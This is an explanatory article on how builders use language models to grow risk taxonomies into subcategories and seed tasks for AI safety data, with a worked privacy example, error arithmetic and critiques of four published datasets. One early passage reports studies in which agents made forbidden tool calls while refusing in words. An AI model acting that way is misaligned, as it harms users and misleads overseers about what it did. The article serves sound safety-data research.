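# Using language models to expand risk categories into subcategories and example tasks

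## How a broad risk category becomes a set of example tasks

A risk hierarchy, or risk taxonomy, is a tree of risk categories in which each level is more specific than the one above. People who train AI models to behave safely use these trees to plan their data. The top level has a few broad categories, such as privacy, fraud or physical harm. The narrowest categories, at the bottom, contain example situations in which the model being trained could do harm. Many people who build these trees now use a language model for much of the work. They give it a broad category and ask for subcategories, then ask it to divide each of those further, and finally ask for example situations.

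Each category in the tree is a node, and a branch is a node plus everything below it. A leaf is a node with no subcategories. An expansion is one request for a node's subcategories, and the generator is the model that answers it. A seed task is a short example request or scenario written for a leaf. Builders later use seed tasks to make full training or test cases.

### Why builders want many risky tasks

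An agent here is a language model that can call tools, for example to read files, send e-mail or change records. Safety training was developed around chat, where models learn to decline harmful requests in words, and it carries over only partly to tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in settings such as pharmacy, finance and education. All six sometimes declined a request in their final message after already making the forbidden call. There were 219 such cases even when the models had standing instructions to check authorisation before calling any tool. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once tools were available.

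Training on chat data, without any tool data, can sometimes close the gap at least partly, but a builder can't count on it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which training on 80 plain-text refusals, mixed with 80 harmless exchanges, cut harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models. A fourth model also began to avoid harmless calls.

Task variety is a separate issue from tools. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one on customer-records tasks, and found that safe behavior generalized to new tasks less well than competence did. When the larger model ignored safety rules, the imitation error rose only from 15.8 on familiar tasks to 16.9 on new ones. When it followed them, the error rose from 16.5 to 25.9.

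The evidence for training on a wider range of tasks is mixed. Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a subset of tasks will be enough. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), more diverse training data helped guard models, which flag bad behaviour in other models, on some unfamiliar failures but had little effect or did some harm on others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic added tool definitions and varied instructions to chat-style training and saw less misbehaviour in agent tests, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, calls the gain "small but significant". They also found that a set of chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of agent scenarios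 28 times its size. Including a wide range of risky tasks therefore looks sensible, but the responses the model learns to give matter at least as much.

### Why they start from categories

If a builder simply asks a model for ten thousand risky office tasks, the results will reflect the generator prior, which is what the model tends to produce before the prompt constrains it, such as the examples it lists first and most often. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* that samples drawn without a plan cluster around the common types and miss the edge cases.

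Prompts in human-labelled datasets also cluster in a few subcategories. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sorted the 148 self-harm prompts in one such dataset by a finer list of behaviours. Most fell under a handful of entries, and emotional harm hardly appeared. The comparison calls for some caution, because GPT-4 helped draw up the list and nearly any collection will look thin beside everything a language model can list, but the clustering is real.

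Categories also give the builder control. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a move from "covering a few typical cases" to deliberately making data for each class. A builder with a tree of categories can set a quota for each leaf and trace a strange example back to the node it came from.

### The procedure, step by step

The top category, or root, needs a definition that states what the agent would have to do for the harm to occur and what lies outside the category. Given only the name "Privacy", which could mean leaked files, camera surveillance or a firm's data-retention policy, a generator will produce tasks about all of these.

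Davidson and colleagues describe one version of the first expansion in full. Their prompt contains the builder's instructions, the node to split, its ancestors (the chain of categories above it) and its siblings (the other children of the same parent). The ancestors are meant to keep the answer relevant to the root, and the siblings show what is already covered. A builder can add a one-sentence definition of every node on the path, which is worth the extra length because a two-word label can be interpreted in many ways.

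A single answer to such a prompt contains mostly obvious suggestions, so Davidson and colleagues ask several times and pool the proposals. A separate model call, the critic, then checks the proposals and adds, removes, merges or rewords nodes. The procedure finishes each level before starting the next. This allows an optional step in which the model reads all the new nodes and writes a plan for the next level, so that separate branches split at a similar level of detail.

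The recursion needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed depth, which Davidson and colleagues let the user choose. A builder could instead stop splitting a category once a single concrete task can fairly represent it. A fixed depth is easier to apply, but after two splits, one branch may be very narrow and another still vague.

In generic form:

```
input: root category and its definition, list of tools,
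       depth D, number of proposals N, tasks per leaf K

level = [root]
repeat D times:
    next_level = []
    for each node in level:
        context  = root definition, ancestors, siblings, node definition
        proposed = ask generator N times for children; pool the answers
        children = critic(context, proposed)   # add, remove, merge, edit
        attach children to node
        add children to next_level
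    level = next_level

for each leaf in level:
    drafts = ask generator for more than K tasks,
             given the path to the leaf, its definition and the tools
    keep up to K drafts that fit the leaf and that the tools can carry out
```

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentAlign* that a model asked directly for agent tasks often writes ones that are only loosely connected to any tool or that lack a detail the agent would need. The tool list therefore belongs in the prompt. The prompt can also name a related category to avoid. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the writing model a description of the target category, together with a sibling category that the text must not exhibit. Requesting several tasks at once also helps because, according to Davidson and colleagues, separate requests with identical requirements tend to produce near-copies.

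Builders then filter the generated tasks. *AgentAlign* checks whether each task has the intended harmful or harmless meaning, and has a model attempt it with the tools to expose missing details. It also pairs risky tasks with harmless ones that use similar actions, so that the trained model doesn't learn to refuse both. Other builders generate more candidates than they need and select from them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), for instance, has a model write 100 candidate scenarios per subcategory and keeps 60, removing poor or out-of-bounds ones and aiming to cover the main risk mechanisms.

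All of these checks operate on tasks that already exist. None of them can supply tasks for a leaf that the generator never proposed.

### An office assistant and personal data

In this example, an agent works for the staff of a medium-sized firm. It can read and send e-mail, open shared files, and read the calendar and the staff directory. The root category is "disclosure of personal data", which means that the agent passes information about an identifiable person to somebody who has no right to it, or passes on more than the purpose requires. The category excludes general account security and business secrets that don't concern a particular person.

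The first expansion might give three children. The second splits each of them; here is the result for the first child only:

```
Disclosure of personal data
  More data than the task needs
    Whole file sent where an extract would do
    Old message thread forwarded with private details in it
    Calendar entry passed on with its reason
  Data sent to the wrong recipient
  Data given to a person with no right to it
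```

For the second expansion, the prompt would include the root's definition, the node "more data than the task needs", and that node's two siblings. Without the siblings, the generator might well put misaddressed e-mail, which has its own place in the tree, under that node.

Each of the three leaves now gets a seed task:

1. The user asks the agent to tell a caterer what the team can eat. The only source is a staff spreadsheet that also holds home addresses and dates of birth.
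2. The user asks the agent to forward the latest message about a late delivery to a client. Further down the thread, a colleague has explained the delay by an illness in the family.
3. The user asks the agent to tell an outside partner why Tuesday's meeting has moved. The calendar shows that a colleague has a hospital appointment.

Nobody in these tasks means any harm. The risk comes from how the agent carries out an ordinary request, and a good answer completes the job with less data, for example by giving a count of vegetarian meals, writing a new two-line message, or mentioning only "a scheduling conflict". Other leaves would produce requests that the agent should decline. In a harmless counterpart to the first task, the user would send the same spreadsheet to the payroll officer who maintains it.

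The filter would drop a draft in which the spreadsheet held only meal preferences, because the agent would have nothing sensitive to disclose. It would also drop a draft that required a phone call, because the agent has no phone.

### Four things that go wrong in the tree

Category drift happens when subcategories or tasks move away from the meaning of the category they were made for. Suppose the generator splits the root category "data given to a person with no right to it" and one of the subcategories is "weak protection of accounts", since weak accounts let strangers in. In the tasks written for that subcategory, users ask the agent how long a password should be and how often to change it. Each step is plausible, but the result is password advice, which the root's definition excludes. A filter that compares each task only with its subcategory will pass all of these tasks, because they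 do fit the subcategory, so the filter must also compare each task with the root.

Now suppose the firm's hierarchy has a second top category, fraud. Under personal data, the generator lists "staff details given in reply to a phishing e-mail" (a message from an impostor who poses as somebody the reader trusts). Under fraud, it lists "impostor messages that ask for employee information". This is cross-branch duplication, where the same subcategory or task appears under two or more parents, often in different words. The critic in the procedure above will probably miss it, because its context covers only one node's family and the duplicate is in another branch. Duplicates unintentionally give a subject double weight. They can also spoil a test if a builder trains on one leaf and tests on its duplicate, believing they differ.

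Some duplicates reflect a real overlap between categories rather than a mistake by the generator. Phishing, for example, concerns both privacy and fraud, but a tree allows it only one place. *ATBench* (2026) addresses this kind of overlap with three separate lists: where the risk comes from, how the agent fails, and what harm results. A phishing case then has an entry on each list, with the impostor's message as the source, the disclosure as the failure, and the stolen money as the harm.

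The small tree above has no node for personal data that the agent puts where many people can open it, such as a folder shared across the firm or the notes attached to a meeting invitation. This must be among the most common ways for an office assistant to leak data, and it involves no single "recipient". The missing node is an omission, a subtype that belongs in the hierarchy but that the generator never listed. Reviewers can spot a drifted or duplicate node by reading the tree, but to find an omission they need an outside list or a good memory. An omission is also more serious higher in the tree, because everything that would have been generated under the missing node is lost too.

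Finally, the tree may suffer from branch imbalance, which means large differences between branches in the number or detail of nodes, or in the number of tasks. For example, the generator may produce twelve children for "data sent to the wrong recipient" (similar names, reply-all, outdated mailing lists and so on) and only two for "data given to a person with no right to it". At ten tasks per leaf, the first branch gets 120 tasks and the second gets 20. The builder can even out the totals with a quota of 60 tasks per branch, but then each leaf in the first branch gets five tasks and each leaf in the second gets thirty, probably with much repetition. Branches with very different numbers of nodes can also have similar numbers of tasks. In the dataset by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the bias category has 562 of the finest entries and the harm category has 165, yet each has between 18,000 and 19,000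 test questions. Some imbalance is appropriate because some risks take more forms than others. It is a fault when it reflects what the generator lists most readily.

### Expanding a hierarchy and sampling from one

Much of the published work called "taxonomy-guided" generation uses a hierarchy that people fixed beforehand and doesn't expand it. A program draws categories from the hierarchy and has a model write matching tasks or whole agent sessions. *AgentDoG* works this way, drawing one category from each of three lists for every session. So do *ATBench*, whose lists have 8, 14 and 10 entries, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, which has 16 set subcategories. This sampling can still produce tasks that drift or repeat each other. But if a subtype is missing from the list, it's because the people who wrote the list left it out, not because of the generator's habits.

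Some projects combine the two approaches. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues first built most of their hierarchy in repeated exchanges with GPT-4 and then sampled from the finished list. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), a model fills the tree from the research literature, so the branches reflect both the papers it retrieves and its own prior. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) restricts the model more. The model matches each fragment of a policy text to an existing leaf or proposes a new leaf in that branch, and people review the result.

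When a dataset samples from a fixed list, a task that drifts from its assigned category suggests a problem in the step where tasks are written. Only a hierarchy that a model has expanded can show how well the model divides a category.

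## What can be calculated about errors in a growing hierarchy

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly small errors add up when a language model expands a hierarchy level by level. The probabilities used below are invented for illustration. Experiments can test some of the assumptions, and they suggest where the arithmetic overestimates or underestimates the errors.

### Two properties of an ideal split

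In an ideal split, every case that belongs to the parent falls under exactly one child. This combines two properties. Mutual exclusivity means that no case falls under two children, and joint coverage means that every case falls under at least one. If S is the set of all cases in the parent, and s_1 to s_n are the sets of cases in its n children:

```
mutual exclusivity:  s_i and s_j share no case, for any i ≠ j
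joint coverage:      s_1, s_2, ..., s_n together make up S
```

*TREESYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires the subcategories in every split to cover the whole category without overlapping. Sorting people by year of birth meets both requirements, but sorting them by nationality meets neither, because some people have no nationality and some have two.

Duplicates break exclusivity, omissions break coverage, and drift brings in cases from outside S. Imbalance breaks neither rule, because a tree can divide a category perfectly and still have 40 leaves in one branch and 5 in another.

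Risk categories rarely cover every risk without overlapping. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks. Many of these classifications aim to be comprehensive and let a risk fall into several categories, while others are compact but leave gaps. On average, the documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains in the repository's combined list. The domains in that list overlap too. The repository also sorts risks by cause, with exactly one answer allowed to each question, but this works only because "Other" is one of the answers. When the question was whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, about a fifth of the risks were classified as "Other".

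Part of the overlap comes from mixing causes with effects. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the repository's domains are meant to describe harms but include AI system failures, which can also be causes. If a faulty system leaks medical records, the case belongs under both failure and privacy. Coverage is difficult because nobody has a full list of the ways to do harm, so nobody can compare the children with S. A builder can formally achieve coverage by adding a child called "other", but a generator that has to write tasks for "other privacy harms" must rely mostly on its own prior.

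### Omission and drift over several levels

Suppose one expansion finds a fraction r of the children that matter, and the tree has d levels below the root. A leaf gets into the tree only if the generator found it and every node above it. If r is the same everywhere, the tree is expected to include a fraction r^d of the leaves that matter.

| r | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
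| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Davidson and colleagues call this progressive coverage loss. Suppose a category should have ten children at every node, and so 1,000 leaves at depth 3, but every expansion misses one child in ten. The miss at the first level removes 100 leaves. The nine expansions at the second level miss one node each, which removes another 90, and the 81 expansions at the third level miss one leaf each, so 729 remain. A miss at the first level loses as many leaves as 100 misses at the third, so a human reviewer with limited time should spend it on the first level.

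Drift can be calculated the same way. If each child has probability q of staying inside its parent's meaning, then q^d of the leaves at depth d are still inside the root category, and the table applies with q in place of r. But the two results are shares of different totals. If r and q are both 0.9, a three-level tree contains 73% of the leaves it should have, and 73% of the leaves it does have belong under the root category.

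The formula for drift assumes that a branch that has left the root category never returns to it. This seems about right, because the generator keeps expanding the stray node. Ghamlouch and Alam (2026) give an example in *ReLTEx*, a method for adding nodes to existing taxonomies, where "overfishing" is proposed as a type of "marine pollution". Expanding that node would produce kinds of fishing. Their program therefore stops expanding a branch when a trained checker's confidence in the new children is much lower than its confidence one level up.

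A critic can raise q. If 10% of children drift and the critic removes half of those and nothing else, q rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the share still inside the root at depth 3 rises from 0.73 to 0.85. Real critics also remove good nodes, which lowers r, so a strict critic can reduce drift but make omission worse. Ghamlouch and Alam hid 52 concepts from a taxonomy of environmental terms and had a small model propose the missing children. With a trained checker, the system restored 18 of the hidden concepts under their original parents. With a language model as the judge instead, it restored only 8, because the judge rejected many valid proposals.

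The value of r also varies within a hierarchy. Earlier work cited by Ghamlouch and Alam found that models do worse on specialised subjects and at deeper levels. If r is 0.9 at the first level, 0.8 at the second and 0.7 at the third, about half of the leaves survive. A builder who checked only the first level and assumed that r stayed at 0.9 would expect 73%.

When r differs between branches, more leaves survive than the average r predicts, but the losses are concentrated in the subjects that the generator handles worst. Suppose the generator finds every child in the half of the branches that cover familiar subjects and 60% of the children in the other half. The average r is 0.8, which according to the table should leave 51% of the leaves at depth 3. In fact 61% survive, because the familiar half keeps all of its leaves and the unfamiliar half keeps 22%.

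The prompt also changes r. In the test with 52 hidden concepts, the model restored 18 when the prompt gave the path to the node and its existing children, 9 when it gave everything below the parent, and 6 when it gave the whole taxonomy. Recoveries therefore fell by two-thirds when the prompt included the whole tree, which a designer might do to prevent duplicates. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a current frontier model may well handle a long prompt better.

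### Whether repeated requests fill the gaps

Builders often ask for the same expansion several times and pool the answers. If each answer independently included a given child with probability r, at least one of N answers would include it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N. With r = 0.8 and three answers, this is 0.992, and the hierarchy would include about 98% of the leaves at depth 3.

The requests aren't independent, though, and even different models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Those applicants are like subtypes that no request lists. Some of the agreement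 is legitimate, since some applicants suit the job less well. But models also agreed on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, so a builder can't expect better generators to differ more in what they miss.

Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula, averaging n equally good forecasters with error correlation ρ is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For these three models, that is 1.2.

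Pooling proposals still helps when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Keeping every sensible proposal is more like counting a question as correct if any model gets it right than like taking a majority vote, provided that the critic recognises a good proposal that comes from only one request. Some of the right answers given by only one model were probably lucky guesses, which aren't possible in an open request for subtypes.

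Pooling requests can't recover children that every request misses. Suppose a node has 20 children that matter, and the generator eventually lists 17 of them but never the other three. Then r can't exceed 0.85, and with that limit at every level, the hierarchy includes at most 61% of the leaves at depth 3.

Shared blind spots also make a natural test for completeness unreliable. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. A builder can do the same with two lists of subtypes. If each list has 20 entries and they share 16, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The pooled list has 24 entries, so only one subtype seems to be missing. But if there are another 15 subtypes that the generator never lists, the estimate is still 25 because both lists lack them.

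### Duplicates from a shared pool of ideas

Suppose that two branches draw their subtypes from the same pool of M ideas, and that idea i comes up with probability p_i. Both branches draw idea i with probability p_i × p_i. Adding this up over the pool gives the collision probability C, the chance that they draw the same idea:

```
C = p_1² + p_2² + ... + p_M²
effective number of ideas = 1 / C
```

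The effective number is the size of a pool of equally likely ideas that would produce duplicates at the same rate. A pool of 100 equally likely ideas has a duplicate rate of C = 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 and an effective number of 100. If ten of those ideas instead come up 8% of the time each, and the other ninety share the remaining 20%, the ten contribute 10 × 0.08² = 0.064 to C and the rest add almost nothing. The effective number falls to about 16, and duplicates become about six times as common, although the pool still holds 100 ideas.

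The number of matching pairs also grows with the tree, because n draws make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If 20 branches draw one idea each, there are 190 pairs, of which about 2 match in the flat pool and 12 in the skewed one. With 40 branches, there are 780 pairs, of which about 8 match in the flat pool and 50 in the skewed one.

A builder can estimate C for a real generator by making separate requests and counting the pairs of answers that match. If 50 requests, each for one subtype, produce 49 matching pairs out of 1,225, C is about 0.04 and the effective number is about 25. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* (Skórski, 2026) proves that no method can estimate C with substantially fewer samples. In the worst case, the sample needed for a given precision grows only with the square root of the number of possible ideas.

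Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied the same reasoning to programs that generate images. Batches of about 400 faces from one program contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggested that it could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. But they warn that a single item that comes up too often can distort the result. If one idea comes up 10% of the time, C is at least 0.01 and the effective number is at most 100, even if the pool contains a million others. So a low effective number shows that a few ideas dominate, but the generator may still be able to produce many more. Arora and Zhang also had to judge by eye which faces were the same. A builder must similarly judge whether subtypes in different words are the same, and a looser standard for a match gives a lower effective number.

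Real branches don't all share one pool. If only a quarter of the draws in each of two branches come from the skewed pool above, and the rest never coincide, the chance of a match falls to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.064, or 0.4%. Duplicates should therefore cluster between neighbouring categories such as privacy and fraud. They should also be rarer among siblings than the formula predicts, because the prompt normally lists the existing siblings.

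The overlap that causes duplicates also means that an idea omitted under one parent can appear under another. The scores that Ghamlouch and Alam report for four models and two taxonomies imply that roughly 6% to 15% of the concepts missing from their original parent appeared under a different one. If a tenth of the lost leaves were recovered this way, the survival rate would rise from 0.73 to 0.76. That gain is small, and a reviewer may not look for the recovered leaves where they appear.

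### Uneven branches and a fixed number of tasks

Suppose a tree has one branch with 40 leaves and another with 5, and the budget is 900 tasks. Dividing the tasks equally among the 45 leaves gives each leaf 20, so the large branch gets 800 and the small one 100. Dividing them equally between the branches gives each branch 450, which is about 11 tasks per leaf in the large branch and 90 in the small one.

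Ninety tasks are a lot for one narrow leaf. If each leaf allows 30 equally likely situations, n tasks cover 30 × (1 − (29/30)^n) of them on average.

| Rule | Large branch: tasks | Large branch: different situations | Small branch: tasks | Small branch: different situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per leaf | 800 | 591 | 100 | 74 |
| Equal per branch | 450 | 380 | 450 | 143 |

If every branch has the same number of tasks, about two-thirds of the small branch's tasks repeat a situation that another task already covers. The whole dataset also covers fewer different situations, 523 instead of 665. Equal branches may still be better for a test that reports one score per branch, because a score from 100 tasks is noisier than one from 450. The loss of variety matters more for training data.

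For leaves that need very many tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest having the model write them in sequence with its earlier attempts in view. In the example, this could bring each small-branch leaf closer to its limit of 30 situations, but its other 60 tasks would still be repeats. With a small budget, some leaves get no tasks at all, since 100 tasks can reach at most half of 200 leaves under any allocation rule.

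A sampling rule cannot restore a subtype that the generator never listed unless tasks written for other leaves sometimes happen to be about it. Let w_l be the share of tasks that the builder assigns to leaf l, and t_l the chance that a task written for that leaf is about the missing subtype. The missing subtype's share of the dataset is the sum of w_l × t_l over all leaves. A sampling rule can change only the weights w_l, so if every t_l is zero, the share remains zero.

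In practice some t_l may be slightly above zero. The office hierarchy had no leaf for personal data left in a widely shared folder, but a model writing tasks about wrong recipients might produce such a case 2% of the time. Even if all 900 tasks came from the wrong-recipient leaf, only about 18 would involve a shared folder. Raising the small branch's quota has the same limit. If the branch has 5 leaves because the generator missed 20 others, a larger quota produces more tasks for those 5, and somebody still has to add the missing nodes to get tasks for the other 20.

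## Reports from builders of safety data for chat models

Four detailed reports from 2023 and 2024 describe early uses of the method to make safety data for chat models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) made HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, by asking ChatGPT for topics, then subtopics, then questions. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) described a Google system in which a model writes separate lists of crimes, text formats and regions, then writes prompts that combine entries from all three. In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) started with two levels of human-made categories and had a model add a third. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate a human-made hierarchy of bias terms to fill seven other risk categories. Their hierarchy, HARM, is the largest of the four, and AgentAlign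 later reused its categories for agent tasks.

| Project | Source of the categories | Categories | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA | ChatGPT | 10 topics, 100 subtopics | 1,960 questions |
| AART | PaLM, a Google model | 70 crimes and harms, combined with text formats and 26 regions | 3,269 prompts |
| SAGE-RT | People (two levels), a Mistral model (third level) | 6 categories, 32 subcategories, about 320 leaves | 51,000 prompt-response pairs |
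| HARM | People (top level and bias branch), GPT-4 with human editing (the rest) | 8 categories, 71 axes, 274 buckets, 2,255 descriptors | 128,766 questions |

Reports like these can show how many categories and tasks a project produced and which prompts it used. Readers can also check for drift and duplicates if the categories are printed. But the reports can't establish that a hierarchy is right, partly because there is no systematic or agreed list of harms, as Khan and Prithula (2026) point out in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*. Each report also describes only one finished set of categories, made with a model now two or three years old. A second run or a current model might produce a quite different set.

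### Academic subjects in place of harms

HarmfulQA shows how strongly the first request shapes the categories. Bhardwaj and Poria asked ChatGPT for ten educational topics with ten subtopics each, and it listed academic subjects such as physics, algebra, poetry and accounting rather than kinds of harm. The harmful material comes only in the next step, when ChatGPT writes 20 harmful questions for each subtopic. The mathematics questions include one about rigging an election with probability theory.

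These odd combinations have some value because they lead to questions that a list of crimes probably never would, such as one about forging medieval maps to claim territory. But the tree has no node for fraud or self-harm, so a builder can't set a quota for either or easily see how much of each the dataset contains. Some questions also aren't harmful, such as one about using neuroscience to make better decisions.

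The prompt asked for ten subtopics under every topic, so the tree's node counts are balanced, but some of the subtopics are padding. For example, three of the ten subtopics of philosophy are ethics, moral philosophy and ethical dilemmas. Duplicates also appear across branches. Anthropology is under social sciences while cultural anthropology is under history, and economics and economic theory are in different branches.

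For chemistry and political philosophy, ChatGPT failed to produce 20 questions in ten attempts, because it either raised a content warning or wrote too few. Bhardwaj and Poria left out both subtopics, and the other 98 gave 1,960 questions. Unlike the omissions discussed so far, this one came after the subtopics were generated, since ChatGPT had listed chemistry but didn't write enough questions for it. A model's refusals are likely to remove the most dangerous branches first, and questions about dangerous substances would fall under chemistry.

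### Lists that nobody edited

AART uses flat lists instead of a tree. In normal use, people edit the lists before the model writes any prompts. Radharapu and colleagues skipped the editing for their demonstration, so the lists printed in the paper are close to raw model output.

They asked for 100 broad concepts of dangerous crimes or illegal activities, and the printed list has 70 entries. It includes both "kidnapping" and "kidnappings", as well as circuses, horse racing and landfills, which have little to do with dangerous crime. Some general entries appear alongside their own subtypes, such as violence and domestic violence, or fraud and credit card fraud. *ATBench* gives this mixing of levels as a reason for avoiding flat lists. The list of text formats contains a full sentence in which the model introduces more examples, apparently because a program treated each line of the answer as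 an entry.

Seven of the 70 entries concern animals, but bribery, extortion and forgery are missing. Radharapu and colleagues also print 42 examples from a slightly different request for harmful crimes and activities. This second list includes all three, and only 18 of its entries appear in the first list under the same name. It has nothing about pollution or cruelty to animals, which the first list covers at length. If the same model wrote both lists, it could already list bribery, and pooling the two would have filled several gaps.

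The system then ran twice for each crime, each time with three formats and three regions chosen at random. Each region should therefore have had a similar share of the prompts, but the output was uneven. Five of the 26 regions (Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia) made up 53.4% of all mentions of a region, compared with the 19% they would have had if mentions were even. Hate crimes, fraud, violence, murder and cockfighting made up 31.6% of all mentions of a crime, compared with 7% if mentions were even.

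Keyword counting explains some of this unevenness. A prompt about credit card fraud also contains the word "fraud", and a prompt set in Rome counts for no region. The counts for cockfighting and Micronesia are harder to explain this way. Some formats were also much more common than others. How-to guides appeared in 5% of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared only once each. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be either their instructions or a bias in how the model combines the inputs. Either way, choosing the inputs evenly didn't guarantee a balanced dataset.

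### A third level under human-made categories

Kumar and colleagues took 6 categories and 32 subcategories from ALERT, a safety benchmark. They prompted a Mistral model with each subcategory and its category, and had it list about ten narrower topics. They wanted the topics to be mutually exclusive, but 30 topic names appear under more than one subcategory. Identity theft appears four times, under cybercrime, privacy, theft and "other" crime.

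The report gives 320 leaves in one place and 279 in another. Splitting the printed lists at their commas gives 316 entries with 279 different names, so the lower figure probably comes from merging entries with the same name. This method is crude because it would merge "trafficking" under firearms with "trafficking" under cannabis, which means something different, and would keep "hate crime" and "hate crimes" as separate leaves.

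Six catch-all subcategories called "other" account for about half of the duplication (19 of the 37 surplus entries). In "other" crime, six of the ten leaves, including robbery and embezzlement, also appear elsewhere in the tree. A prompt with only the category and subcategory doesn't specify what "other" should exclude. Listing the leaves of the neighbouring subcategories in the prompt would have helped.

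The tree also contains a case of drift. Under chemical weapons, the model listed six entries about illegal drugs and four about explosives, grenades and rocket launchers, but none of the ten is a chemical weapon. The name of the parent category, "Guns and Illegal Substances", probably caused this, since the entries fit it fairly well. The list also omits actual chemical weapons, and its drug entries duplicate a separate top category.

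Elsewhere, some leaves are about preventing harm rather than causing it. Eight of the ten leaves under biological weapons cover topics such as treaties, countermeasures and emergency response. Smoking cessation and self-harm recovery are also leaves. This may be because safety training made the generator more inclined to list protective topics. The next step is to generate harmful prompts about these topics, and the results can be strained.

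A second model writes blog posts, articles and similar texts about each leaf, and the Mistral model extracts prompts from them. Kumar and colleagues count more than 1,500 topics at this stage. They expect the long texts to bring in aspects missing from the leaves, but they don't measure how often this happens. As evidence of diversity, they report that different types of prompt form separate clusters and that prompts rarely share long runs of words, but both could be true of a dataset that covers few kinds of harm.

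### How GPT-4 filled seven categories by analogy

Zhang and colleagues chose HARM's eight top categories themselves, from the research literature and their own experience with chat models. For bias, they used HolisticBias, an existing list divided into axes (broad themes), buckets (groups within a theme) and descriptors (single terms). They had GPT-4 build the same three levels for the other seven categories, and refined the results in repeated exchanges with it. In the privacy category, for example, online tracking is an axis, data brokers a bucket and data reselling a descriptor.

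Without the human-made bias branch, the tree has 59 axes, 196 buckets, 1,693 descriptors and 110,375 questions. The last two columns of this table are ratios of the published counts.

| Category | Axes | Buckets | Descriptors | Questions | Descriptors per bucket | Questions per descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and Illegality | 10 | 35 | 409 | 15,502 | 11.7 | 38 |
| High-stakes Professional Guidance | 6 | 27 | 342 | 12,790 | 12.7 | 37 |
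| Environmental and Social Ethics | 8 | 30 | 235 | 11,098 | 7.8 | 47 |
| Misinformation and Truthfulness | 16 | 50 | 193 | 13,775 | 3.9 | 71 |
| Unethical and Immoral | 12 | 31 | 186 | 21,894 | 6.0 | 118 |
| Harm and Safety | 2 | 6 | 165 | 18,940 | 27.5 | 115 |
| Privacy | 5 | 17 | 163 | 16,376 | 9.6 | 100 |

Harm and Safety has nearly as many descriptors as Misinformation, but they are in 6 buckets instead of 50, so its average bucket is about seven times as large.

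The subject matter must explain some of this difference. Misinformation consists of many false beliefs, each with its own topic, so it needs many small categories. For example, one path in that branch runs from technology myths to modern technology to 5G. The ways people hurt themselves or others fall more naturally into a few large groups.

GPT-4's way of making lists probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues print the whole self-harm axis, which has three buckets: physical harm (30 descriptors), emotional harm (30) and risky behaviours (29). The subject itself is unlikely to divide so evenly. More likely, somebody asked for 30 entries per bucket, or GPT-4 defaulted to lists of about that length.

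Some entries look like padding to reach the number. The emotional bucket has "hopelessness" and "overwhelming feelings of hopelessness", as well as "self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing". The risky behaviours bucket has "reckless behaviors" and "recklessness". Zhang and colleagues say that GPT-4 "excels in enumerating similar concepts within a certain topic". This helps to fill a bucket but doesn't help much to find missing ones.

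The analogy with bias may have encouraged the synonyms. A bias test can benefit from including two words for the same group, because a model may respond to one with more prejudice than to the other, but two words for hopelessness are less likely to lead to different questions.

The third possible influence is the editing, but Zhang and colleagues don't record which entries GPT-4 proposed and which they added, removed or moved. A reader could still get some evidence about the cause of the size differences by merging the near-synonyms in every branch. If Harm and Safety shrank from 165 descriptors to 80 while Misinformation stayed near 193, much of the difference in bucket size would come from how the lists were padded. If both shrank by a similar share, the subject would be a better explanation.

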